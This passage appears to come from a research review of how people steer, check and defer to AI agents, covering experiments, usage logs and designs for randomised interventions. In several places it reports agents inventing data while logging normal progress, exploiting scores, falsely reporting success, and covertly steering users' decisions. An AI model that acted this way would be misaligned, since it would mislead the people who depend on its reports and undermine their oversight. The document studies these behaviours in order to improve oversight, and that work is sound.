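The example of the bills also shows why it is hard to step in at the right time. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely mentioned their mistakes. An agent might log that it was extracting data from five receipts while it was inventing the entries, so someone following the log would see no reason to intervene.

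Some freelancers in the study chose to use AI themselves. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair the results. These figures come from only about a dozen pieces of work, and freelancers handed the whole task to AI in only about three of them. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and the researchers suggest that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over the whole task.

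### Five minutes of steering

The weaker agents in these experiments lacked information or basic skills, but a strong agent can also get stuck. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* reports a test with Claude Opus 4.7. Prolific sells access to human participants for research, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI development needs people.

The agent used autoresearch, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets an agent run one experiment after another. The agent had to improve a very small language model using pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labelled. The score was the share of new pairs on which the trained model matched the label. The untrained model scores 0.5 by definition.

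The agent had 50 attempts over about eight hours, but five failed for technical reasons before it could begin. It reached 0.508 once but could not repeat the result. Its final version scored 0.492, which by this measure was slightly worse than the model it started with.

A researcher then opened a new session with the same AI model, showed it the record of the 50 experiments, and asked it to review them and propose something new. The AI suggested training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a technique called LoRA, and using only the pairs with a clear winner. This scored 0.628. The AI then proposed doubling the size of the added set, which raised the score to 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on guidance and suggested no particular method.

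Prolific asked about 300 people to compare responses from the versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the first steered version to the untrained model 66% of the time, and the second 60% of the time. They preferred the two unsteered versions to the untrained model about 52% of the time, which could easily be chance.

The person did not give the agent a new technical idea. The agent had itself listed LoRA as something to try around the tenth experiment, but it never followed up. The autoresearch loop prompted it only to plan the next experiment, and it kept adjusting the same few settings. The person's request to take stock made it review the whole record. Prolific acknowledges that a program could make the same request at regular intervals, so a person might not be needed.

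The test did not include that comparison. It also involved only one autonomous run, and another might have tried LoRA. In the new session, the AI saw the full record, worked in a different program and could discuss its plans with a researcher, so we can't tell which of these changes made the difference. Still, two extra attempts in the original loop probably would not have closed the gap, given how little the previous 50 had achieved.

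People's preferences also differed from the score. The second steered version scored highest, but the first did better overall in the human comparisons. The labels came from GPT-4, so a model could raise its score by imitating the kinds of responses GPT-4 tends to favour. Some participants complained that responses were too long or robotic. Prolific emphasises the strong correlation of 0.8 between the score and the human ranking of the four trained versions. With only four versions, however, a random ordering would match at least that well one time in six.

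### Comparing the designs

The experiments steered very different agents in very different ways:

| Agent | What people added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A different vague direction for each agent | Score rose from just under 0.7 to 0.97 |
| Anthropic's agents in development runs | A fixed workflow | Worse results |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A detailed research idea | No clear difference |
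| GPT-4o | Correct data and the right method | Score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 |
| Manus | The files it needed | Completed a task it had failed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A request to take stock and try something new | Score rose from 0.492 to 0.648 |

Only the test with Opus 4.8 both used detailed ideas from experienced researchers and repeated the comparison many times, and it showed no benefit. The successful interventions mostly required little expertise, with people finding files, naming broad topics or asking a general question. The hints given to GPT-4o contained more knowledge, but they came from people who already knew the answers.

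The strength of the model explains part of the pattern. GPT-4o and Manus failed at tasks a competent office worker can do, so people had obvious ways to help. But Opus 4.7 is newer than the model in the April study and still gained from a simple prompt. The program around a model can matter as much as the model. The August agents began each round in a fresh session, compared several methods, and could see what the others had tried. This gave them regular chances to reconsider, which Prolific's agent got only when a person stepped in.

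By the strict definition, only the April study points to synergy in research. The humans alone scored 0.23, the undirected agents just under 0.7, and the directed agents 0.97. That is a large gain from a few short directions, but it comes from one team of each kind, on a score that agents had learned to exploit. If the one-shot human ideas count as the human-alone arm, the August study found augmentation without synergy, because agents given a human idea did much better than the humans had but no better than agents without one. The hint experiment and Prolific's test had no human-alone arm, so they can show only that steering improved on the AI alone.

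The scores also differ in how closely they match what people wanted. GPT-4o could earn 0.85 for a wrong advertising plan, and Prolific's participants did not favour the version with the highest score. The August researchers did the most to guard against such mismatches, using several benchmarks, a hidden test and separate audits of the model's behaviour. Their result is therefore the strongest evidence here against the value of human starting ideas. It also depended on people deciding what to measure, as they did in every experiment.

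In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when and how people would help. None followed an expert who watched a strong agent through a long project and chose when to step in. Such an experiment would test how well the expert can tell when the agent is wrong, as well as how good their advice is.

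## Trials of whether experts keep their own judgement

An expert who defers to an agent, adopting its choices where the task called for the expert's own judgement, also adopts its mistakes. Their errors are then highly correlated, so pairing them gains little. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic published a trial that tested this assumption in October 2026.

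### An agent whose preferences came from a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to estimate the effect of a policy or treatment. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test of their knowledge, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The participants worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8 (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

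The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to expand it or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. Along the way they faced the following choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
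|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time at enrolled and other farms | Compare farms directly, adjusting for their differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All member farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

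Each of the four analytical choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put the service above or below the board's threshold.

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

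The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, even for a decision on which nearly all analysts agree, because the agent would favour the popular option for only half of the analysts. Analysts therefore chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

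Both options had to be defensible for the trial to test independence. If one had been clearly better, analysts who followed the agent would have been right in some cases and wrong in others, and the trial would have mixed influence with accuracy. The 86% shows that a coin flip settled most of the choices the experts were supposed to make. It does not show that the agent made the analyses less accurate, because following the agent is not an error when both options are reasonable.

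Measuring harm requires a task in which some options are worse than others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes such a trial by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 participants made everyday decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker. Some of the AI advisers were secretly set up to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and most participants still called them helpful. But the participants were not experts doing their own work, and these advisers were designed to mislead them.

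In the coin-flip trial, about 60% of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed with them, 新智元 reports. That was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed. Crowd workers in the ChatBench experiment deferred to GPT-4o at a similar rate, but GPT-4o was usually right, whereas the analysts were switching from one defensible position to another.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

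### The recommendation, and who gets the credit

The result for the final recommendation is less certain. Recommendations differed by 17 points depending on whether the agent preferred rolling out or discontinuing the service, but a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the preference had no effect (p = 0.069). Analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend against their own estimate when the agent favoured doing so, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so there was less evidence than for the four analytical decisions. The board's threshold also gave analysts a rule they could apply without the agent's advice.

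The agent may have influenced the recommendation more through the estimate than through its advice on what to recommend. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted whether an analyst would recommend rolling out or discontinuing from only the coin flips for the four analytical decisions. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's advice on what to recommend and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

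Afterwards, participants accurately recalled most of their decisions, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The analysts may still have been aware of the influence, since people asked to justify a choice may give their reasons without saying where they came from. The researchers leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager who read the justifications would have had little indication that the agent had shaped the analysis. Experts may not notice the influence themselves. A writer in The Transmitter describes checking for AI's influence by asking whether it feels like influence, but that test could miss it.

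### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

Accepting the agent's choice of method may have been sensible, since it saves time without reducing accuracy if the alternatives are equally defensible. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and that the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90.

That comparison is weak because only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to do so, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care. The trial also had no AI-alone arm, so we don't know whether the agent would have produced equally sound analyses without the analysts.

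Deference does more harm when several experts are supposed to check one another. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) note in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that independent teams testing the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions. Their disagreement shows readers that the answer depends on the analysts' choices. If every team followed an agent with the same preferences, the teams would agree even though the answer was still uncertain, so ten experts would provide little more evidence than one.

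It is unclear how far the 86% applies to ordinary work, because the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. An agent that mentions an option in passing might have less influence. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline result for the recommendation.

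### Whether expertise helps people catch an error

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a task for which their AI agent's usual approach was wrong. There were five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Participants thought aloud while they worked for 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

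The task came from a hiring test for data scientists. Applicants normally had several days to complete it, without AI. Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave the company, but the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that information.

The researchers had tested an agent by giving it the task in a single prompt. The agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which is a form of label leakage. Suppose someone labels every employee who works long hours and attends few meetings as a likely leaver, then trains a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model will look very accurate, but it will have learned only the labelling rule.

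Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a model, and 11 of them introduced label leakage without noticing. Ma and colleagues classed the eight participants with the highest self-rated expertise in data science as experts and the other 12 as novices. Of those who trained a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices made the error. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

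Expertise made a clearer difference to understanding. Experts scored 51% on average on questions about the data and the model they had built, while novices scored 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Only two of the eight experts produced a fully working model with example outputs, compared with six of the 12 novices.

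Much depended on how people used the agent:

| How they planned the work | Participants | Experts among them | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and split up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

(Completeness measures how much of the required work was present, and validity how well it avoided errors such as leakage.)

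Participants who controlled the work more closely understood it better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less (−0.59). The short time limit probably strengthened this trade-off. The careful participants might also have finished if they'd had the several days that job candidates had.

People who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, with a correlation of 0.68, but their work was no more complete or valid. Trust was also correlated with understanding. However, the more expert participants tended to trust AI more, and a sample of 20 is too small to separate the influence of trust from that of expertise.

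Here too, people's own accounts were a poor guide to how much they relied on the agent. Seven of the 12 novices said they kept more control over AI than the researchers observed, and none said they kept less. Some experts overstated their control and others understated it. Some of the gap may exist because participants were describing their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar.

Using the agent does not fully explain the poor checking. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed a finished analysis whose text did not match its near-zero correlations, and none of them noticed the mismatch. People who rarely compare a claim with the numbers behind it will miss an agent's errors even if they have formed their own view of the problem.

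Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses to test. Participants chose how to work, so the study cannot show that exploring the data first would have helped the people who pasted in the instructions.

### Human checkpoints in social science

In both of those studies, people decided when to question the agent. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a system that stops at fixed points for a human decision. The system proposes a research question, plans a study, analyses an existing dataset and writes a paper, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing the reasoning and writing. A researcher selects the question, reviews the plan for establishing cause and effect, and decides whether the paper is fit to publish.

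The comparison system ran from start to finish without human intervention, so it was a true AI-alone arm. Each system completed 100 runs across four datasets. Three experts, who did not know which system had produced each paper, judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal claim was credible and whether the text matched the results. A run counted as a failure if the output that went forward had a critical defect in any of these areas.

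The AI alone failed in 72% of runs, while the system with checkpoints failed in 16%. The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China (88% against 16%), a dataset that probably appeared rarely in the model's training.

These figures exaggerate what the people contributed, because the system with checkpoints also used better software. It prepared and analysed the data with fixed code, while the AI-alone system wrote new code each time. Zhu and colleagues separated the two changes in another 80 runs, 20 for each combination:

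| Share of runs that failed | No human checkpoints | Human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | 70% | 45% |
| Fixed code | 35% | 20% |

Checkpoints lowered the failure rate by 25 percentage points with AI-written code and by 15 with fixed code. Fixed code lowered it by 35 points without checkpoints and by 25 with them. Fixed code therefore helped more than the people at the checkpoints did, and it takes none of an expert's time during a run. Across both kinds of code, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

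The measure of failure also favoured the checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues counted a researcher's refusal to publish a flawed paper as a success, so a researcher who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero. The AI-alone system had no way to refuse to publish.

Refusals seem to have greatly reduced the number of failures. The judges found the causal claim not credible in 35 of the 100 runs with checkpoints, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with this defect were therefore not counted, presumably because the researcher had stopped them. The share of runs with this defect fell from 69% to 35%, a substantial improvement but much smaller than the fourfold drop in overall failures.

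Stopping a bad paper is still valuable. In one run, the system estimated how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme, but a standard test showed that their trends already differed before it began. The AI reviewers played down the problem in early drafts but later treated it as a reason not to publish, and the researcher then rejected the paper. An AI reviewer with the power to reject papers might also have stopped it, but the experiment did not include one.

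The experiment had no human-alone arm, so it cannot establish synergy. Zhu and colleagues also did not record how long the researchers spent at the checkpoints. A run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost $0.80 to $1.50 in AI fees, so even a few minutes of an expert's time could cost more than those fees.

It also did not test whether the researchers kept their own judgement. They had to approve each plan before seeing the final estimates, which prevented them from choosing a method because they liked its result. But the AI had proposed the questions and the plans, which could have influenced the researchers just as the agent influenced the analysts in the coin-flip trial. A person at a checkpoint can also catch errors without much independent thought by enforcing a rule, such as rejecting any study that fails a standard test.

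### Ways to stay independent

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the strongest arguments for both sides. They tested neither idea. Their results suggest that having a view first is not enough to make experts keep it, since about 60% of the analysts who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Writing the view down beforehand might make it easier to defend, and would at least show how often experts switched.

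One data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues argued for starting without the AI: "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." This participant understood the model perfectly but finished only an eighth of the work. Some AgentDS competitors also reasoned through each problem before using an agent. Neither study randomly assigned people to work this way, so those who did may have been more skilled to begin with. The best order may also depend on the task, since the doctors in the diagnosis study described earlier did better when ChatGPT went first.

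Turner recommends giving the agent standing instructions to state each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Another option is to run several agents separately. Bertran and colleagues found that AI analysts working independently on one dataset reproduce much of the variety seen among human teams. An expert who saw several defensible analyses with different conclusions would be less likely to mistake one agent's choice for the only reasonable one. There is no evidence yet that either approach reduces deference.

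Researchers could test all of these safeguards by repeating the coin-flip trial with some analysts recording their choices before they hear from the agent, others seeing arguments for both sides, and the rest working as before. If a safeguard works, the rate of agreement with the agent should fall from 86% towards 50%. Researchers would need a second trial, using tasks with known answers, to test whether the safeguard also makes the results more accurate.

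## Usage records: when experts intervene and what follows

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided when and how people could step in. AI companies keep records of ordinary work, in which people correct an agent whenever they see fit. These records cover far more tasks than any experiment, and the people in them work on their own projects. But nobody chose at random which tasks would get human help, so it is hard to tell from the records whether the help made a difference.

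### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

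Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on the task rather than the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner, while an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce.

Claude took more actions per prompt for users with more expertise, typically five for a novice and 12 for an expert. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic accounted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

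Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone used the results, so a classifier judged success from the transcript. "Verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

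The measures of expertise and success overlap, which may exaggerate the link between them. Expertise ratings depended partly on what users asked Claude to verify, so asking for tests could both raise a user's rating and produce the evidence that counted as verified success. This overlap cannot explain the whole pattern, because novices also did worse on a looser measure that required no firm evidence. They achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher.

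Anthropic suggests that expertise helps partly because experts can steer the agent. But experts may also write better first instructions, and the records do not separate these effects. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. The records also do not show what Claude would have achieved if the user had left after the first prompt.

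### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does in response to one prompt.)

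Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input. They are also unusually heavy users, since the data covered people who had signed up within the previous five months, and anyone with 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day.

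The approval figures also come from an older version of the product, which asked for permission by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode has replaced this manual review as the default on most plans, and that users had approved 97% of the requests. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but a person who approves nearly everything may not be checking much.

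Interruptions are only a small part of steering, so a study that counts only interruptions would miss most corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Objections after the agent had finished were about ten times as common, following 45.7% of prompts.

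### When research work gets stuck

Research teams have started to keep similar records. Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Atria Dawn*, studied their own development of an AI model of that name, using agent logs and 769 task records from 56 people. For each task, participants recalled the most consequential difficulty and what got the work moving again. They described 588 difficulties:

| What moved the work forward | Share of tasks |
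|---|---|
| A person added context or clarified requirements | 35.2% |
| A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| A person edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| A person arranged resources | about 2% |
| A person took over | 0.7% |
| The agent recovered by itself | 23.0% |
| Nothing (left unresolved) | 1.0% |

People therefore helped in 76.0% of these tasks, nearly always by telling the agent something and leaving it to do the work. They took over in only about four tasks. Similarly, when the agent's output needed substantial revision, the AI made the changes after human feedback in 75.4% of those tasks, and a person edited the output directly in 19.2%.

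The 76.0% figure probably overstates how often agents need help. Participants reported only the most consequential difficulty in each task, so the records leave out the smaller errors that agents fixed. People may also remember the problems they solved themselves better than those the agent solved.

Guo and colleagues emphasise that humans kept control of the important choices. The AI proposed 64.6% of methods and parameters, but humans made the final choice in 85.5% of cases. Making the final choice is weak evidence of independent judgement, because the analysts in the coin-flip trial also made the final choices and usually chose whatever the agent had been told to favour.

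OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on coding agents that the company's researchers used. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. The figure shows that steering and success often occurred together, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's conclusion that agents still need significant steering to succeed.

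### Why the records can mislead

People tend to step in when an agent is struggling, so the tasks in which they intervene would have had worse results anyway. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and struggles with 600 of them. Without help, it succeeds in 20% of the tasks it struggles with and 90% of the others. An expert's help raises the first figure to 60% and makes no difference to the second. If the expert steps in on 500 of the difficult tasks and 100 of the others, the records will show:

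| | Expert steps in | Expert stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent struggling | 300 of 500 succeed | 20 of 100 succeed |
| Agent doing well | 90 of 100 succeed | 270 of 300 succeed |
| All tasks | 390 of 600 (65%) | 290 of 400 (72.5%) |

The agent alone would have succeeded in 480 tasks, and the agent and expert together succeeded in 680, so the expert added 200 successes. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the expert did harm.

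In the same example, 390 of the 680 successes (57%) involved an intervention, so OpenAI's figure of "more than half" would describe these records accurately. But if the expert's help never turned a success into a failure, 190 of those 390 tasks would have succeeded without it. The help was then necessary for only the other 200, or 29% of the successes.

*CANDID* (2026) reports a real case of this problem. An automatic system changes an agent's next action when the agent seems stuck in a loop, and many of these changes preceded a failure. *CANDID* warns against blaming the changes for the failures, since the system acts mainly on difficult tasks that may fail even after a sensible correction.

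The bias can also make interventions look more effective than they are. Experts may step in more often on valuable tasks they understand, where their clear instructions already give the agent a better chance of success. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of 500 familiar tasks and 40% of 500 unfamiliar ones, and the expert's interventions have no effect. If the expert intervenes in 300 familiar tasks and 50 unfamiliar ones, the success rate will be 74% with an intervention and 52% without, a 22-point difference that the interventions did not cause.

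Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude improved over those months, which could explain both changes. Anthropic reports that business customers who used the new automatic mode completed about 25% more code changes than those who did not, but more productive teams may have been the first to adopt it.

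How much of an agent's code survives can depend on how closely people check it. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of the agent's code survived in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% where people and the agent shared the writing. The agent may have written better code when left to itself, or its users may have accepted worse code. A security scan somewhat supports the second explanation, finding 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything and 0.15 when the two shared the work. These were different developers on different projects, though, so the type of software could also explain the gap.

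A falling intervention rate is ambiguous too. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI models share simple mazes with people. On each turn, the model could move its own marker or give the move to the person. Three models that could solve the mazes alone gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person's marker was closer to the exit, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, involved the person regardless of who was closer. Two agents could ask for help equally often, one because the person was in a better position and the other because it could not do the task. Li and colleagues could distinguish these cases only because they had first tested each model alone. They also served as the human players, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people in general behave.

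### Withholding help at random

An experiment can avoid these biases by identifying moments when help seems necessary and providing it in a random subset of them. This is easiest when a program provides the help. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at Meta that watches coding agents and sends them a corrective message when they get stuck in a loop, ignore instructions or misuse a tool.

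In a randomised experiment, the messages reduced misbehaviour from 18.6% of the system's checks to 15.1%. The system checked every session for problems but sent messages in only a random subset. The messages looked more effective when judged by an AI, which decided that the agent had recovered in 91% of the 5,194 cases where it received one message.

The first figure counts recoveries and the second counts problems at regular checks, so they measure different things. Still, the gap between the two groups would probably have been much larger if agents had rarely recovered without a message. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had already recovered by the time a delayed message arrived. A high recovery rate after help is weak evidence that the help worked unless we also know the recovery rate without it.

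Researchers can make a closer comparison by copying the agent's entire working environment. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes stopping an agent at a given point and continuing from there twice, once with help and once without. The average effect of the help is the share of all tasks it turns from failure to success minus the share it turns from success to failure. The override formula subtracts spoiled answers from fixed ones in the same way.

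*ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a control. The researchers return the agent to an earlier step, replace its action with a proposed correction and run it from there five times. They then run it five more times from the same step with its original action. The second set of runs shows how often the agent recovers without the correction, including any benefit from restarting at that point.

Copying is difficult when the work involves other people or events that nobody can repeat. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, use a design that does not need it. Each time an agent reaches a decision that someone could review, the equivalent of a coin flip determines whether the review happens. The agent then carries on, and there may be many such coin flips before it finishes. The effect of intervening at one point is

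b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | H = h]

Here Y(1) is the final result if someone intervenes at that point, Y(0) is the final result if nobody does, and H is everything recorded up to then. E is the average over all runs with history h. Because chance alone decides whether someone intervenes, researchers can estimate this effect by comparing similar moments with and without an intervention.

The design can also estimate the gain from a whole policy, such as "review every cancelled order", over never intervening, which is the AI-alone arm. This is harder because few runs have no interventions. If a coin flip decides whether to intervene at each of ten steps, only one run in 1,024 has none on average, so Sawarni and colleagues have to rely on a statistical model and its assumptions. In a simulated customer-service job, they found that reviews helped with several kinds of order-handling steps. In a second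 set of tasks, the effect varied with the agent and the skill involved.

Sawarni and colleagues made a random choice at every eligible step, whereas an expert steps in only when something looks wrong. A study could let experts watch an agent and write corrections whenever they wanted, then randomly select which corrections the agent received. The expert would have thought the work needed help whether the correction was delivered or withheld, so neither group would start with easier tasks. The seeding experiment described earlier used a similar comparison for starting ideas, but not for corrections made along the way.

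In such a study, someone who did not know which corrections had reached the agent should judge the final results. The researchers should record the time experts spend watching the agent as well as writing corrections. They should always deliver a correction that would prevent serious damage, such as deleting a customer's data, although the study could not then measure the value of those corrections. Some runs should get no expert help, to allow a direct comparison with the AI alone.

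### Missing requirements and mistaken methods

Even a well-run study would soon be out of date if it treated all interventions alike. Some interventions supply a requirement that no agent could have known. If a developer asks for "pagination" and the agent builds a page that scrolls endlessly, the developer has to explain that they wanted numbered pages. Other interventions correct the agent's method, such as when it blames a build failure on old temporary files but the real cause is a wrong file path. A better agent might find that error without help.

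Existing records give only a rough idea of how common each kind is. In the Atria Dawn project, the two were about equally common, at 35.2% for context and requirements and 34.7% for diagnosis and method. But some of that context may have been in files that a more thorough agent would have read. Anthropic's February study puts "missing technical context or corrections" in a single category, which accounts for 32% of interruptions. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through.

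In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of surveyed developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. The first answer does not distinguish unclear instructions from clear ones that the agent misread.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to separate these causes by using an AI model to find and classify 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 real coding sessions. The model attributed 36.5% of breakdowns to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction, more than twice the 15.4% it attributed to unclear or incomplete instructions. Causes were hard to classify. The model could not determine the cause in 26.9% of breakdowns, and it agreed with human experts on only 72% of a sample.

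Tang and colleagues also found that 91% of the breakdowns with a visible resolution ended only after the developer objected. This is weaker evidence that agents need people than it may seem, because the researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer objected or corrected the agent. The data therefore exclude errors that agents fixed before anyone complained and errors that developers quietly fixed themselves. The 91% figure also covers only the 9% of breakdowns that had a visible resolution.

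Programs can already make some of the corrections to a coding agent's method that would otherwise need a person. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes small AI models that check the agent's next action and either allow it, redirect the agent or pause for human input. These models raised task completion by up to 14% on one set of programming problems. At Meta, the automatic messages slightly reduced how often engineers stepped in, by 4.2% per session.

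Better agents also seem to need less technical correction. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, breakdowns per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code made up a shrinking share of these breakdowns, while violations of explicit instructions and false reports of success made up a growing share. Developers were also moving to different tools and tasks over that period, so better models may not be the only reason for these changes.

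If a person can state a missing requirement at the start, a fair comparison should include it in the AI-alone arm's instructions too. Otherwise, steering will appear to provide a benefit that a fuller first instruction could have provided. But people do not always know in advance what to specify. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often mentioned a brand only after they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. A more capable agent could ask about the brand first, but a person would still have to answer.

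## Whether people can keep pace with agents

Better agents may need fewer corrections, but companies are also running many more agents. A person can make only a limited number of corrections in a day, even if every one improves the result. Anthropic's study of its own staff is the most detailed evidence so far on how close people are to that limit.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines employment records, logs of AI use, calendars and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the company's research organisations, the ratio was 19 to one.

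The ratio depends on some generous definitions, described in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper. The count covers only sessions that employees ran themselves and assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, so shorter waits may count as agent work. When an agent delegates to subagents, each subagent's time counts, so four running in parallel for 15 minutes add one agent hour, though the employee may see only one combined answer.

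Even so, the ratio limits how much attention people can give agents. Employees who did nothing but supervise could spend an average of ten minutes on each hour of agent work at six to one, and about three minutes at 19 to one.

Commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. In *The Agent Workforce Kit*, Dominguez (2026) advises discounting this figure in particular. A commit can be any size, so agents could raise the count just by saving more often. Deals per salesperson, which are closer to a finished result, rose 1.7-fold, but demand for Anthropic's products was also growing fast.

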